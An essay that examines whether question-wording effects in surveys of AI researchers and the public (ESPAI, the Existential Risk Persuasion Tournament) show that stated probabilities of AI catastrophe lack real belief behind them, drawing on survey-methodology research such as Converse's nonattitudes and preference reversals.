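# Does wording sensitivity show that AI risk probabilities are made up on the spot?

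## What does it mean to say that a probability was made up on the spot?

In October 2023 the research organisation AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something comparably bad, and randomly assigned them different versions of the question. One group of 1,321 gave a probability that "future AI advances" would cause extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and their median answer was 5%. Another group of 661 gave a probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10% (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

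That is the wrong way round, because losing control of AI is one of the ways advances in AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Random assignment should also have given both groups of researchers much the same range of opinions. If every researcher had reported a settled, coherent opinion they already held, the median for loss of control should have been 5% or below, apart from chance differences between the groups.

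A difference like this is a wording effect, meaning a difference in answers caused by how the question is asked, including the answer format and any examples given with it. Some people conclude from wording effects on AI risk numbers that the researchers had no opinion about the chance of extinction and invented a number because the survey asked for one. Others point out that a shift from 5% to 10% is small when some researchers answer 0% and others 50%, and conclude that the researchers plainly disagree about something. Checking the forecasts won't settle the matter, because if extinction happens, nobody will be left to score them. Much of the available evidence comes from how people answer and what makes their answers shift.

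### What kind of number it is

A stated probability of AI catastrophe (informally, a "p(doom)") is the probability of a particular event, usually by a deadline and sometimes under an assumption. The event may be extinction alone, or it may also include permanent disempowerment. The deadline may be 2100 or a hundred years from now, or there may be none. For one question in the 2023 survey, respondents had to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Two people who both say 10% may therefore have answered different questions.

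An AI risk probability is not a frequency either. A car insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the odds of a catastrophic asteroid impact from thousands of small impacts and some physics. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that neither method is available for AI, which leaves the forecaster's own judgement.

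A judgement of that sort can express a credence, which is the degree of belief a person has in a proposition, from 0 to 1. Someone who knows that a coin is fair has a credence of 0.5 in heads. Someone with a credence of 0.05 in rain tomorrow would consider a bet on rain at odds of 19 to 1 fair. A credence can also be imprecise, meaning that it is a range. It is ordinary to have a credence of "somewhere between 1% and 20%", and a respondent who has one but must enter a single figure has to pick that figure somehow. Narayanan and Kapoor think that every forecaster of AI catastrophe is in roughly this position.

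### The two surveys, and how to read their figures

The 5% and the 10% come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among researchers who publish at leading AI venues. In 2023, 2,778 researchers responded, 15% of those invited.

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which it describes in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term forecasts, and 89 experts in fields relevant to existential risk. They estimated the probabilities of disasters from AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons, and the institute paid bonuses for persuasive reasons.

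Medians need some care because a few high answers can raise the mean without changing the median. For example, the answers 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60% have a median of 5% and a mean of 15.2%. The ESPAI answers are skewed in the same way. The question with a median of 5% had a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, quotes that mean for comparison.

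A median can also jump when opinion has barely moved. People like round numbers, so their answers pile up at 5% and 10% with little in between. Among the researchers with the median of 5%, 47% gave a probability of at least 10%; among those with the median of 10%, 51% did. So about four more researchers in every hundred stood at or above 10%, which happened to carry the group past the halfway mark, and the median doubled. (Chance alone would open a gap that wide between groups of these sizes roughly one time in ten. On this cut, then, the opening contrast is suggestive and no more, though far larger wording effects exist, including one of nearly six orders of magnitude among members of the public.)

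The XPT's AI experts gave a median probability of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100. A quarter of them said 0.25% or less, and a quarter said 12% or more.

The ESPAI contrast comes from a split sample, in which surveyors randomly assign respondents different versions of a question. Of 1,000 respondents, 500 might see one version and 500 the other. Because the assignment is random, any difference too large to be luck can be attributed to the wording. But no respondent answers both versions, so the results can show that the wording changed the group's answers without showing whether it changed everyone's a little or a few people's a lot. That distinction matters for determining who has a belief.

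The remaining tool is log-odds, which for a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Going from 5% to 10% raises the log-odds from −2.94 to −2.20, a distance of about 0.75. Going from 50% to 55% also adds five percentage points but raises the log-odds by only 0.20. The choice of scale matters because so many AI risk estimates are small. Someone who drops from 1% to one in a million has moved by less than one percentage point, but by 9.2 in log-odds. Anyone who calls a wording effect "large" or "small" is relying on one of these scales, often without saying which.

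### Two arguments

The no-belief reading, set out as an argument, runs:

1. Irrelevant changes of wording change the probabilities that people state for an AI catastrophe.
2. A person with a real belief about that probability would state the same number under either wording.
3. So the people who state these probabilities have no belief about the matter.

The evidence must test the second premise, that wording wouldn't affect a real belief. Surveys can show that answers move, although someone has to check each time that the change of wording was irrelevant (a question with a hundred-year deadline should get a lower answer than one without a deadline). But the second premise is a claim about minds, and no survey median can establish it. Taken strictly, it looks false. If some people are asked for a friend's height in centimetres and others in feet and inches, the averages will probably differ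 a bit, because people round differently in the two systems. Nobody would conclude that they have no idea how tall their friends are. A defender of the no-belief reading therefore needs a weaker premise, such as that a real belief wouldn't move *this much*, and must then say how much is too much.

The real-disagreement reading runs:

1. Changes of wording move the stated probabilities only a little.
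2. People who answer the very same wording state very different probabilities.
3. Differences between people that wording cannot account for are differences in what they believe.
4. So people really do disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe.

People who make this argument tend to leave the third step unstated, though it is the one that most needs evidence. Suppose every respondent answered by rolling a die with 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60% on its faces. The answers would vary widely and rewording the question would not affect them, but no one would be disagreeing. A wide spread that persists after rewording could therefore come from either real disagreement or noise.

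The XPT gives some reason to think that the spread in forecasts is not just random. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's minds over four months of discussion, even with incentives to share their best arguments. People who had picked their numbers at random would presumably have had no reason to stick to them. Still, people also stick to things they have merely said in front of others, and Karger and colleagues suspect that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought.

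The factual premises of the two arguments can all be true together. Suppose a new wording doubles everyone's odds, while people's answers under either wording range from one in a thousand to one in two. Irrelevant wording has then changed the answers, as the no-belief reading requires, but only a little compared with the gaps between people, as the real-disagreement reading requires. Measuring the wording effect more precisely would therefore not settle the dispute. It would help to know whether someone can hold a belief and still answer differently when the question is reworded, and whether the gaps between people would remain if the same people answered again.

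### Constructed, unreliable, absent

The phrase "made up on the spot" can mean that the respondent constructed the answer when asked, that the answer is unreliable, or that there is no belief behind it. People switch between these meanings, but none of the three claims follows from the others.

A constructed answer is one that a person works out when asked, rather than retrieving it from memory. Most people would construct the answer to 17 times 24, but they would still believe it and get the same answer tomorrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only a few of an ordinary adult's beliefs can be at the fore of the mind at any one time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls these occurrent beliefs and the rest standing beliefs. A researcher who has never put a number on the risk of extinction may still hold standing beliefs about how fast AI is improving and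 how well people can control it, and may be able to work out a number from them in a minute. Whether survey respondents actually do this is a separate question.

Reliability, in the sense that survey methodologists use, is the share of the variation in answers that would reappear if the same people were asked again. At a reliability of 0.8, four-fifths of the variation between people would come back and one-fifth would not. This has nothing to do with being right. Someone who has given 90% every year since 2010 is perfectly reliable and may be badly wrong. (In arguments about AI risk, "unreliable" often means inaccurate or unjustified, which is a different complaint.)

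A wording effect is not direct evidence of low reliability. Suppose that switching to the phrase "human inability to control" adds 0.75 to every respondent's log-odds. An answer of 1% becomes 2.1%, 5% becomes 10%, and 30% becomes about 48%. Every answer has changed, but the respondents are still in the same order, and each might give the same number again whenever they saw the same wording.

The most drastic possibility is that the respondent has no belief to report. Survey researchers call an answer given without an opinion a nonattitude. The worry is plausible here. Respondents to the 2023 ESPAI could skip almost any question, yet on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it, while only 10.3% reported having given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Someone offered $50 to complete a 15-minute survey could easily type a number that reflects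 no belief. But someone who has thought only a little about the subject may still have a vague opinion.

Whether a person's answers are stable doesn't settle whether there is a belief behind them. A person whose credence is a range from 1% to 20% might answer 3% in March and 15% in June, and those answers would be unreliable even though a belief lies behind both. Another person might have picked up "10%" from friends and recite it to show that they belong to the group. Narayanan and Kapoor think something like this happens among people who worry about AI safety, where a high p(doom) seems to have become a way to signal commitment. Someone who does this retrieves the number from memory rather than constructing it, so they would give the same answer under any wording, but that answer need not express a degree of belief in anything.

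In the debate over AI, Narayanan and Kapoor lean towards the no-belief reading, describing subjective probabilities as "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main complaint, though, is that nothing justifies the numbers, and someone who reports a feeling as a number is still reporting something. Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, leans towards the real-disagreement reading. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, she describes the finding that the median researcher gives at least a 5% chance to extinction or something similar as "robust across question variants", but the first limitation she lists is that "experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable".

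## How far do AI risk numbers move when the question changes?

Differences between survey answers about AI range from undetectable to a factor of 600,000, but the size of a difference is a poor guide to whether the answers are inconsistent. A coherent person gives the same answer when two questions ask for the same quantity in different words, and never gives an event a higher probability than a broader event that includes it. For other pairs of questions, there is no logical limit on how far the answers can differ, and a gap between two groups may just mean that each answered the question it was asked.

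### Four questions about catastrophe

In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers about catastrophe in four ways. Everyone got a question about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the survey's name for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. One of the five possible impacts was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Near the end of the survey, each person also got one of three questions, at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace and colleagues report these results:

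| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI having an "extremely bad" impact | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| "future AI advances" causing extinction or similar | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" causing it "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

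The hundred-year question leaves out any later catastrophe, so it should get lower answers than the undated one, and it did. The share of researchers who answered 10% or more was 47% for the undated question and 41% for the hundred-year one, a difference that chance would rarely produce between groups of this size. The researchers seem to have taken the time limit into account, so the wording changed the answers without anyone being inconsistent.

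The deadline moved more people across the 10% line than the words about control did, but the medians don't show this. The medians with and without the deadline are both 5%, because fewer than half of each group answered 10% or more. The loss-of-control group was the only one in which more than half did, so its median was twice as high, at 10%.

The widest gap among the three extinction questions is between loss of control (51%) and the hundred-year deadline (41%). These figures are consistent because each question covers some extinctions that the other leaves out. For example, only the loss-of-control question covers an uncontrollable AI causing extinction in 2200, and only the hundred-year question covers people using a controllable AI to design a weapon that kills everyone in 2060.

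That leaves one real conflict, between the 51% for loss of control and the 47% for all AI advances together, and it has the smallest margin of the three pairs. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, the medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022. This makes chance only slightly less plausible as an explanation, because only 149 and 162 people answered the two questions that year, and a few different answers could have moved either median.

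Some of the excess may come from respondents misreading the question about "human inability to control" AI causing extinction. They may think it asks how dangerous such an inability would be if it came about, which would warrant a higher answer. AI Impacts tries to catch misunderstandings by having test respondents talk aloud as they take the survey, but nobody can rule this one out from the medians.

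The question that everyone got is harder to interpret. It asked respondents to suppose that HLMI will exist at some point and then divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Their mean for the worst outcome was 9%, against 16.2% for the undated extinction question. I would expect the reverse, if anything, since AI presumably has more ways to cause extinction in a world with HLMI than in one that may never develop it. The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, because a catastrophe caused by some lesser AI counts only under the extinction question, and because a respondent might count some kinds of disempowerment as "on balance bad". I suspect the format is responsible for the gap.

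Someone who divides 100% among five outcomes has to leave room for the good ones, while the extinction question mentions only the catastrophe. The extinction question also came later, at the end of the survey. Each person answered both kinds of question, so anyone could use the anonymised data that Grace and colleagues published to count how many people's answers differed between the two, and by how much.

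Medians also shift when the listed outcomes stay the same. Grace and colleagues mention a 2019 survey of researchers who had published at two of the same conferences. It used the same five outcomes, and its median for "extremely bad" was 2%, compared with 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 ESPAI surveys. In log-odds, the step from 2% to 5% is 0.95, somewhat more than the 0.75 between 5% and 10%. Differences in the year, the respondents and the rest of the questionnaire were enough to produce this shift.

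### Every task or every job

Among AI researchers, the large wording effects are on dates. AI Impacts asked one random group when HLMI would be feasible and another when "full automation of labor" (FAOL) would be, meaning that people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In aggregate, the 1,714 researchers asked about tasks gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, while the 774 asked about occupations gave a 50% chance of FAOL by 2116.

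The gap was even larger than 69 years in two other rounds of the survey. In 2022, the dates were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for full automation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which covers the first round, reported a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years and of full automation within 122, although Grace and colleagues regarded the two questions as logically similar.

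The surveyors get these dates by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found the gap in the raw 2023 answers too. Researchers asked for a probability 20 years ahead gave a median of 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL, a difference of 3.0 in log-odds, or about four times the difference between 5% and 10%. Researchers asked when the chance would reach 50% gave medians of 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL.

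These answers are inconsistent if a job is just a bundle of tasks. Machines that can do every task can then do every job, so FAOL can't arrive after HLMI, yet the answers put it later by most of a lifetime. Adamczewski accepts roughly this view and treats the two as framings of one question. Grace and colleagues write more cautiously that HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to suggest that it is close, and that they do not know what accounts for the gap. The definitions leave little room to argue that a job such as a surgeon's is more than the sum of its tasks, because both exclude work in which being human is an advantage in itself, and both concern feasibility, not adoption.

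The two versions also differed in more than their definitions. Only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". An assumption like that can properly bring a forecast forward, but it can't do so by enough. Take someone who gives both of the median answers for 20 years ahead. If HLMI brings full automation with it, then

P(FAOL) ≥ P(no disruption) × P(HLMI if no disruption),

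so 0.02 must be at least 0.30 times the probability of no disruption. That probability can then be no higher than about 7%. Our respondent would have to be 93% sure that something will seriously disrupt science within two decades, and it is hard to believe that the typical AI researcher thinks so.

The questions leading up to FAOL are a more plausible explanation. Respondents first had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate a date for it too, so they had a hard case fresh in mind when they reached the question about all occupations. The HLMI group had no such warm-up. Because the occupation wording and the warm-up questions came together, we can't tell from the survey how much of the 69-year difference is due to each. One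 way to find out would be to give half of the HLMI group a warm-up question about the last task to be automated.

Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly. They asked researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time, then assumed progress would continue at the same rate. If an area had covered a fifth of the distance in five years, for example, the whole distance would take 25 years. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years from the HLMI question and far from the 93 years from the FAOL question. This does not establish that FAOL is the outlier, because the projection concerns separate areas of research, and nobody knows what fraction of them must reach human level before machines can do everything.

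### Asking for a year or for a probability

A forecast of when something will happen can be drawn as a rising curve that shows the probability that it will have happened by each year. A surveyor can name a year and ask for the probability, or name a probability and ask for the year. Both questions are about the same curve. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, they also think the chance will reach 50% in 30 years.

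AI Impacts gave half its respondents fixed years (for high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, 10, 20 and 40 years ahead) and asked for probabilities. It gave the other half fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for numbers of years. In 2023 the fixed-years group put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, compared with 17 years for the fixed-probabilities group.

In Adamczewski's tabulation of the raw medians, researchers asked when the chance would reach 50% said 20 years, but those asked for the probability at 20 years said 30%. Their median did not reach 50% until the question about 40 years.

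A difference in meaning can't explain this effect. In the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues called the two forms of the question logically equivalent, apart from sampling different points on the curve, but said respondents had not treated them that way. They saw the effect in all their prediction questions and in pilot studies. Their regression for HLMI, which controlled for region, seniority and citations, implies that the fixed-probabilities form brought the predicted date about 29% closer.

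The effect is not confined to remote or frightening events either. For the automation of retail sales jobs, Adamczewski found that a 50% chance by 2043 was the median view in the fixed-years group. In the fixed-probabilities group, 85% of the answers put the 50% point at that date or earlier. If an effect like this proved that people had no opinion about HLMI, it would prove the same about shop assistants. (Perhaps it does, but fewer people would want to say so.)

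Confusion explains some strange answers, but probably not this difference. Grace and colleagues discarded 555 answers from 206 people in 2023 because the probability of reaching a milestone fell over time, which is impossible. They calculated the figures of 34 and 17 years after removing those answers.

The choice of form may affect how sceptics answer. Someone who thinks that HLMI will never come can answer 0% for all three years in the fixed-years form. In the fixed-probabilities form, the same person has to think of writing "never" in a box meant for a number of years. Some did, and the researchers recorded their answers as 100 million years. Others may have typed a large but ordinary number, which would make the group look less sceptical than it was.

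A survey on another subject casts some doubt on how general the effect is. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system will have subjective experience, meaning that it feels and perceives the world from its own point of view. They also asked some people for the probability by fixed dates and others for the date matching fixed probabilities, and found no significant difference in the median forecasts (p = 0.88).

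Their raw answers are less consistent than that. AI researchers in the fixed-date group gave a median of 70% for the year 2100, while those in the fixed-probability group named 2100 as the year for 90%. Among the public, the fixed-date group gave 60% for 2100, while the fixed-probability group expected 90% by 2075. So the two question forms seem to produce similar forecasts around the middle of the curve but different ones near the top. Fixed-probability respondents in this survey could not choose "never", and Dreksler and colleagues suspect that this made their forecasts earlier.

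None of these surveys shows how one person answers the same question in both forms, but such a design is possible. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) ran a series of surveys in which 1,147 people each answered two sets of forecasting questions twice, with the form reversed the second time. The questions covered various topics and were used to compare how well the two forms measure forecasting skill. The same design with questions about HLMI would show whether most researchers shift their answers a little or a few shift theirs a lot.

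### One in thirty million

The largest wording effect on record comes from the public. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US according to a post Bridget Williams wrote with the institute. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

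The institute then surveyed the same sample again. This time it first showed people ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "1-in-X" for each risk. The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

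The AI figure had fallen from 2%, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. The drop was slightly less than two percentage points, but in log-odds it was 13.3, nearly eighteen times the distance between 5% and 10%. A government deciding what to spend on prevention could hardly treat the two figures as equivalent.

The two median answers are logically inconsistent, because they can't both describe what the same people think about the same risk. "2%" and "1 in 50" are the same number, and how often lightning kills people is not evidence about AI. The examples might legitimately teach someone what very small probabilities look like, though, and a person who had typed 2% to mean "hardly any chance" might then correct it.

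The cause is much less clear, because the follow-up changed several things at once. It asked for odds instead of percentages and added examples. People were also answering for a second time, and those who came back may have differed from those who did not.

The format could matter a good deal. People mostly see percentages used for things that might well happen, such as rain or an election result, and "1 in X" used for lotteries. A risk of 0.1% sounds small, while the same risk written as 1 in 1,000 sounds rather alarming, so someone who means "possible but very unlikely" may write quite different numbers in the two formats. The examples could matter too. The median for extinction from any cause was close to the odds of a newborn becoming president, which could have happened if people looked for a very unlikely event on the list and placed extinction next to it. Being asked a second time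 may have given people a chance to reconsider, but that alone probably wouldn't change the answer by a factor of 600,000.

Examples do not always change answers. In the 2023 ESPAI, 1,329 researchers were asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and half of them saw an extra example of such research, about measuring bias in AI models. Grace and colleagues found no detectable difference between the two groups' answers. But the example contained no number, and respondents chose an answer between "much less" and "much more", so the example gave them no value to anchor on.

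To separate the effect of the answer format from that of the examples, a surveyor would need to vary them independently. One group would see the lightning example as a percentage (about 0.0003%) and answer in percentages. Another would see only everyday examples, such as the 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five, and answer in the 1-in-X format. Tiny answers mainly in the first group would suggest that the examples produce them, while tiny answers mainly in the second would point to the format.

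The ratio of the median for AI to the median for extinction from all causes held fairly steady between the two surveys. It was two-fifths in percentages and half in the 1-in-X format. A ratio of medians is a crude measure and may conceal a lot of movement by individuals. Still, respondents seem to have kept some sense of how much AI contributes to the danger, even as their estimates of the overall danger fell drastically.

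Katja Grace, in the AI Impacts FAQ, doubts that this result undermines the 5% medians in her own surveys. She argues that a researcher whose real guess was 0.0001%, but who felt they had to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%. If the 5% answers stood for tiny probabilities, then either those higher answers would also have to be overstated, or the true distribution would have many entries above 10% and strangely few around 5%.

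Her argument about rounding counts against the idea that people have a tiny number in mind and fail to type it, but not against the idea that they have no particular number in mind and base their answer on the format. The public's median for extinction from any cause was also 5%, after all, and it still fell to 1 in 15 million.

Grace's other doubts are harder to answer. As of October 2025 she knew of only one observation of the effect, which she calls "extreme and surprising". *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts among five topics for further study, so the institute evidently saw a problem to work on. The percentage figure also varies between surveys. An earlier survey of US respondents by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found a median of around 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, although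 the most common answer was about 1%. Different people answered that survey, so the gap between 15% and 2% can't be attributed to wording alone.

Grace also points out that even if the effect proved common, that wouldn't settle whether answers in the 1-in-X format were any more reliable than the ordinary ones. There is some reason to think they are not. The superforecasters were among the least worried participants in the institute's tournament, yet their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, more than 100,000 times the public's figure of 1 in 30 million.

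## Why would an unstable answer mean that there is no opinion behind it?

When a new answer format moves a median from 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million, the change may suggest that the respondents had no opinion in the first place. The best-known argument for a conclusion like that comes from the political scientist Philip Converse's *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), which predates any survey about AI. His evidence was that Americans often gave a different answer when interviewers asked them the same question, in the same words, two years later.

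### The same question three times

Converse used a panel survey, in which interviewers asked the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960 whether they agreed with statements about public policy. On a typical statement, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews. If everyone had tossed a coin, ten in twenty would have. Members of Congress were not interviewed a second time, but Converse guessed from how well their answers matched their votes that eighteen in twenty would have kept to their side.

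The least steady answers were about whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. Timing was Converse's main reason for rejecting the explanation that people who switched sides had replaced one real opinion with another. If people changed their minds gradually, their 1956 answers should have predicted their 1958 answers better than their 1960 answers, because they had twice as long to change by 1960. But the 1956 answers predicted both about equally well.

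Total support for each policy hardly moved either. As Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, a review of the dispute, explains, real conversions in one direction would have had to cancel those in the other almost perfectly. (A steady total is therefore no sign of steady individuals. The ESPAI's 5% median for an "extremely bad" outcome could have held from round to round even if every researcher had changed their answer each time.)

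Converse concluded that some people had a fixed opinion and gave it every time, while the rest had no opinion and picked a side as if at random. He called this a "black and white" model because it excludes anyone whose opinion is weak or slowly changing.

To see why the model fits the timing, suppose that 300 people out of 1,000 have fixed opinions, half of them for private business and half against, and that the other 700 toss a coin at every interview. Two years later, all 300 give the same answer as before, and so do 350 of the coin-tossers by chance, for a total of 650, or 65%. A correlation measures how well the earlier answers predict the later ones, where 0 means not at all and 1 means perfectly. When opinion splits evenly, the correlation equals the share who stayed minus the share who switched, here 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. After four years it is still 0.30, because the 300 haven't moved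 and each coin toss is independent of the earlier ones.

Now suppose that all 1,000 people have real opinions, and that a random 35% of them switch sides in each two-year period. The two-year correlation is still 0.30. After four years, 42.25% have never switched (0.65 × 0.65) and 12.25% have switched and then switched back (0.35 × 0.35), so 54.5% are on their original side and 45.5% are not. The correlation would therefore fall to 0.545 − 0.455 = 0.09, but the panel showed no such fall.

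Converse also ran a sharper test of his model. Under the model, anyone who switched answers between 1956 and 1958 must be a coin-tosser, so their 1958 answer should be useless for predicting their 1960 one. Those who gave the same answer both times are a mixture of opinion-holders (300 in the example) and coin-tossers who repeated their answer by chance (350), so the correlation between their 1958 and 1960 answers should be 300/650, or 0.46. For the real question about power and housing, he calculated that the correlation should be 0.00 among those who had switched and 0.47 among those who had not. The actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49.

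He estimated that less than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on that question. Answers to his other questions fitted the model less well, which he attributed to a small number of people who had really changed their minds.

Converse's conclusion was about particular questions, and he did not infer that most people have no political opinions. A person might have firm views on foreign aid and none on housing. The same respondents were far steadier about which party they supported. People who had brought up a subject in the interview without prompting also gave substantially steadier answers on it than the public as a whole, though still not as steady as party loyalties. His conclusion depended on a specific pattern of instability, in which answers switch back and forth with no overall drift.

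### A law that did not exist

Another way to find out whether people answer without an opinion is to ask about something nobody could have an opinion about. George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked about a "Public Affairs Act" they had made up. In their 1980 study, according to Smith, 33% of a sample from the Cincinnati area took sides on it.

Whether people give an opinion depends a lot on how easily they can decline. HuffPost's *Beware* (2013) describes one of the group's experiments, in which 24% gave an opinion on the act when the interviewer offered no way out, and 4% did when "haven't thought much about this issue" was an option. *Opinions on Fictitious Issues* (Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick, 1986) attributes such answers to the pressure people feel to respond, which interviewers add to by how they ask and how they handle a "don't know". A high response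 rate is therefore weak evidence that people have opinions. The researchers in the 2023 ESPAI skipped very few questions, but being free to skip a question is not the same as seeing "haven't thought much about this" among the answers.

The people who took sides on the imaginary law were not answering at random, however. HuffPost and the pollster YouGov repeated the experiment in 2013 and told some respondents that President Obama wanted to repeal the act. In this group, 39% of Republicans disagreed with repeal, compared with 3% of Democrats. When others were told that Republicans in Congress wanted to repeal it, 28% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans disagreed. *Fictitious issues revisited*, a British study, similarly concluded that people answer such questions by working out what they probably mean and responding in line with their party loyalties. The people who did this tended to say they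 were interested in politics, but to know less about it.

Smith cites a study that asked about the Monetary Control Act, a real but very obscure law. Many people seem to have favoured the act because they wanted to curb inflation and assumed from its name that it was meant to do so. The act was actually about bank regulation. These people had no opinion on the act, but they did have one on inflation, and they would probably give the same answer again next year.

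In the same way, a researcher who has never considered extinction could answer from a general optimism about technology and be very consistent. (This can be useful if the general attitude is what the surveyor cares about. *Is Public Opinion an Illusion?*, a reply to a later book by Bishop, argues that well-designed questions generally reveal coherent collective preferences even on obscure issues.)

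### Values without a price

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a different kind of instability, using pairs of bets. Suppose one bet gives you a 90% chance of winning $10 and another gives you a 10% chance of winning $90. Both are worth $9 on average. When people choose between bets like these, many take the likely win. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, many ask more for the long shot, perhaps $15 compared with $8 for the likely win. Someone who gives both answers has contradicted themselves, because if the long shot is worth more to them, they should have chosen it.

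This is a preference reversal. A common explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so people naming one start from the $90 and don't come down far enough, while people choosing between the bets pay more attention to the risk of winning nothing. People who answered by tossing a coin would also contradict themselves, but they would choose the long shot and ask more for the likely win just as often as the reverse. An experimenter can predict the instability in the bets from the form of the question, so they are a closer parallel to wording effects than Converse's panel is.

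Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, apply the idea to surveys that ask what people would pay to protect nature. They cite experiments in which people put a higher price on a better camera or video recorder than on cleaner air, but favoured the cleaner air when they compared the two directly. They quote an earlier paper's question about preferences that depend on the method of asking: "in what sense do they exist?" They answer that people can care strongly about clean air without having a dollar figure in mind. People create the figure when surveyed, and the details of the survey affect what it is.

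Their best evidence is a 1979 study about how serious different causes of death are for society. One group compared a death from each cause with a loss of $1,000,000 and said how many times as bad the death was. Another group did the same with a loss of $10,000. The two groups gave almost identical multipliers, although the $10,000 group's should have been about a hundred times larger if people had even a rough dollar value in mind. For a death caused by alcohol, the average multiplier was 0.91 in the first group and 0.89 in the second, which implies a social cost of $910,000 in the first and $8,900 in the second.

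Yet the two groups agreed closely on how 34 causes of death compared, with a correlation of 0.94 between their average multipliers. Gregory and colleagues conclude that the respondents had reliable views about which deaths were more serious, but did not represent that seriousness in money. The public's answers about extinction look similar, since the ratio of the AI median to the median for all causes stayed fairly steady when the format changed.

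People also have trouble with parts and wholes when they don't have a figure in mind. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch found that Toronto residents were willing to pay almost as much to clean up the lakes in a small area of Ontario as to clean up all the lakes in the province. They thought people were paying for the moral satisfaction of contributing, which a small cause provides nearly as well as a large one. Gregory and colleagues suggest that people had no well-defined price for lakes. Either explanation would make answers insensitive to how much the question covered, and the same insensitivity is puzzling when loss of control gets a higher median than all AI advances together.

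Unstable answers don't imply that people have nothing in their heads. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, argue that people construct specific preferences from more basic values, looking for cues as they do so ("labile" means easily changed). On this account, the specific answer may be new and heavily influenced by the question, but the values behind it are not. Gregory and colleagues add that experience makes it easier to put a price on things. People know roughly what groceries are worth to them because they buy them every week, but they are less sure about houses and may not link wilderness to money at all. By that standard, stating a probability of human extinction is like pricing wilderness, because hardly anyone has practice at it.

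The analogy between prices and probabilities has a limit, though. Gregory and colleagues want surveyors to help people build a defensible value, because they don't think people have a hidden one already. That makes sense for a preference, which need not match anything outside the person. But a probability of extinction is a judgement about what will happen, so it can be badly wrong even if it was carefully built.

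### Maybe the question is at fault

Several political scientists concluded from Converse's panel that he had blamed the respondents for the survey's faults. Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, rejected his estimate that only 20 to 30 per cent of the public had true attitudes. They treated an attitude as a range on a scale, much as an imprecise credence is a range of probabilities. Someone's mood, recent events or an awkward question can then shift their answer within the range without changing the attitude.

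Their best example is party loyalty, the most stable answer in the panel. Between 1956 and 1958, 39% of respondents changed their position on a five-step scale that ran from strong Democrat to strong Republican. About half of these changes were only between "strong" and weaker support for the same party, and most of the rest were into or out of calling oneself independent. Among those who named one of the two parties both times, only 5% changed party. The 39% figure therefore doesn't show that two-fifths of respondents had no party loyalty. A finer scale gives people more chances to be inconsistent, and a percentage scale has 101 whole-number steps, so some movement between them is expected.

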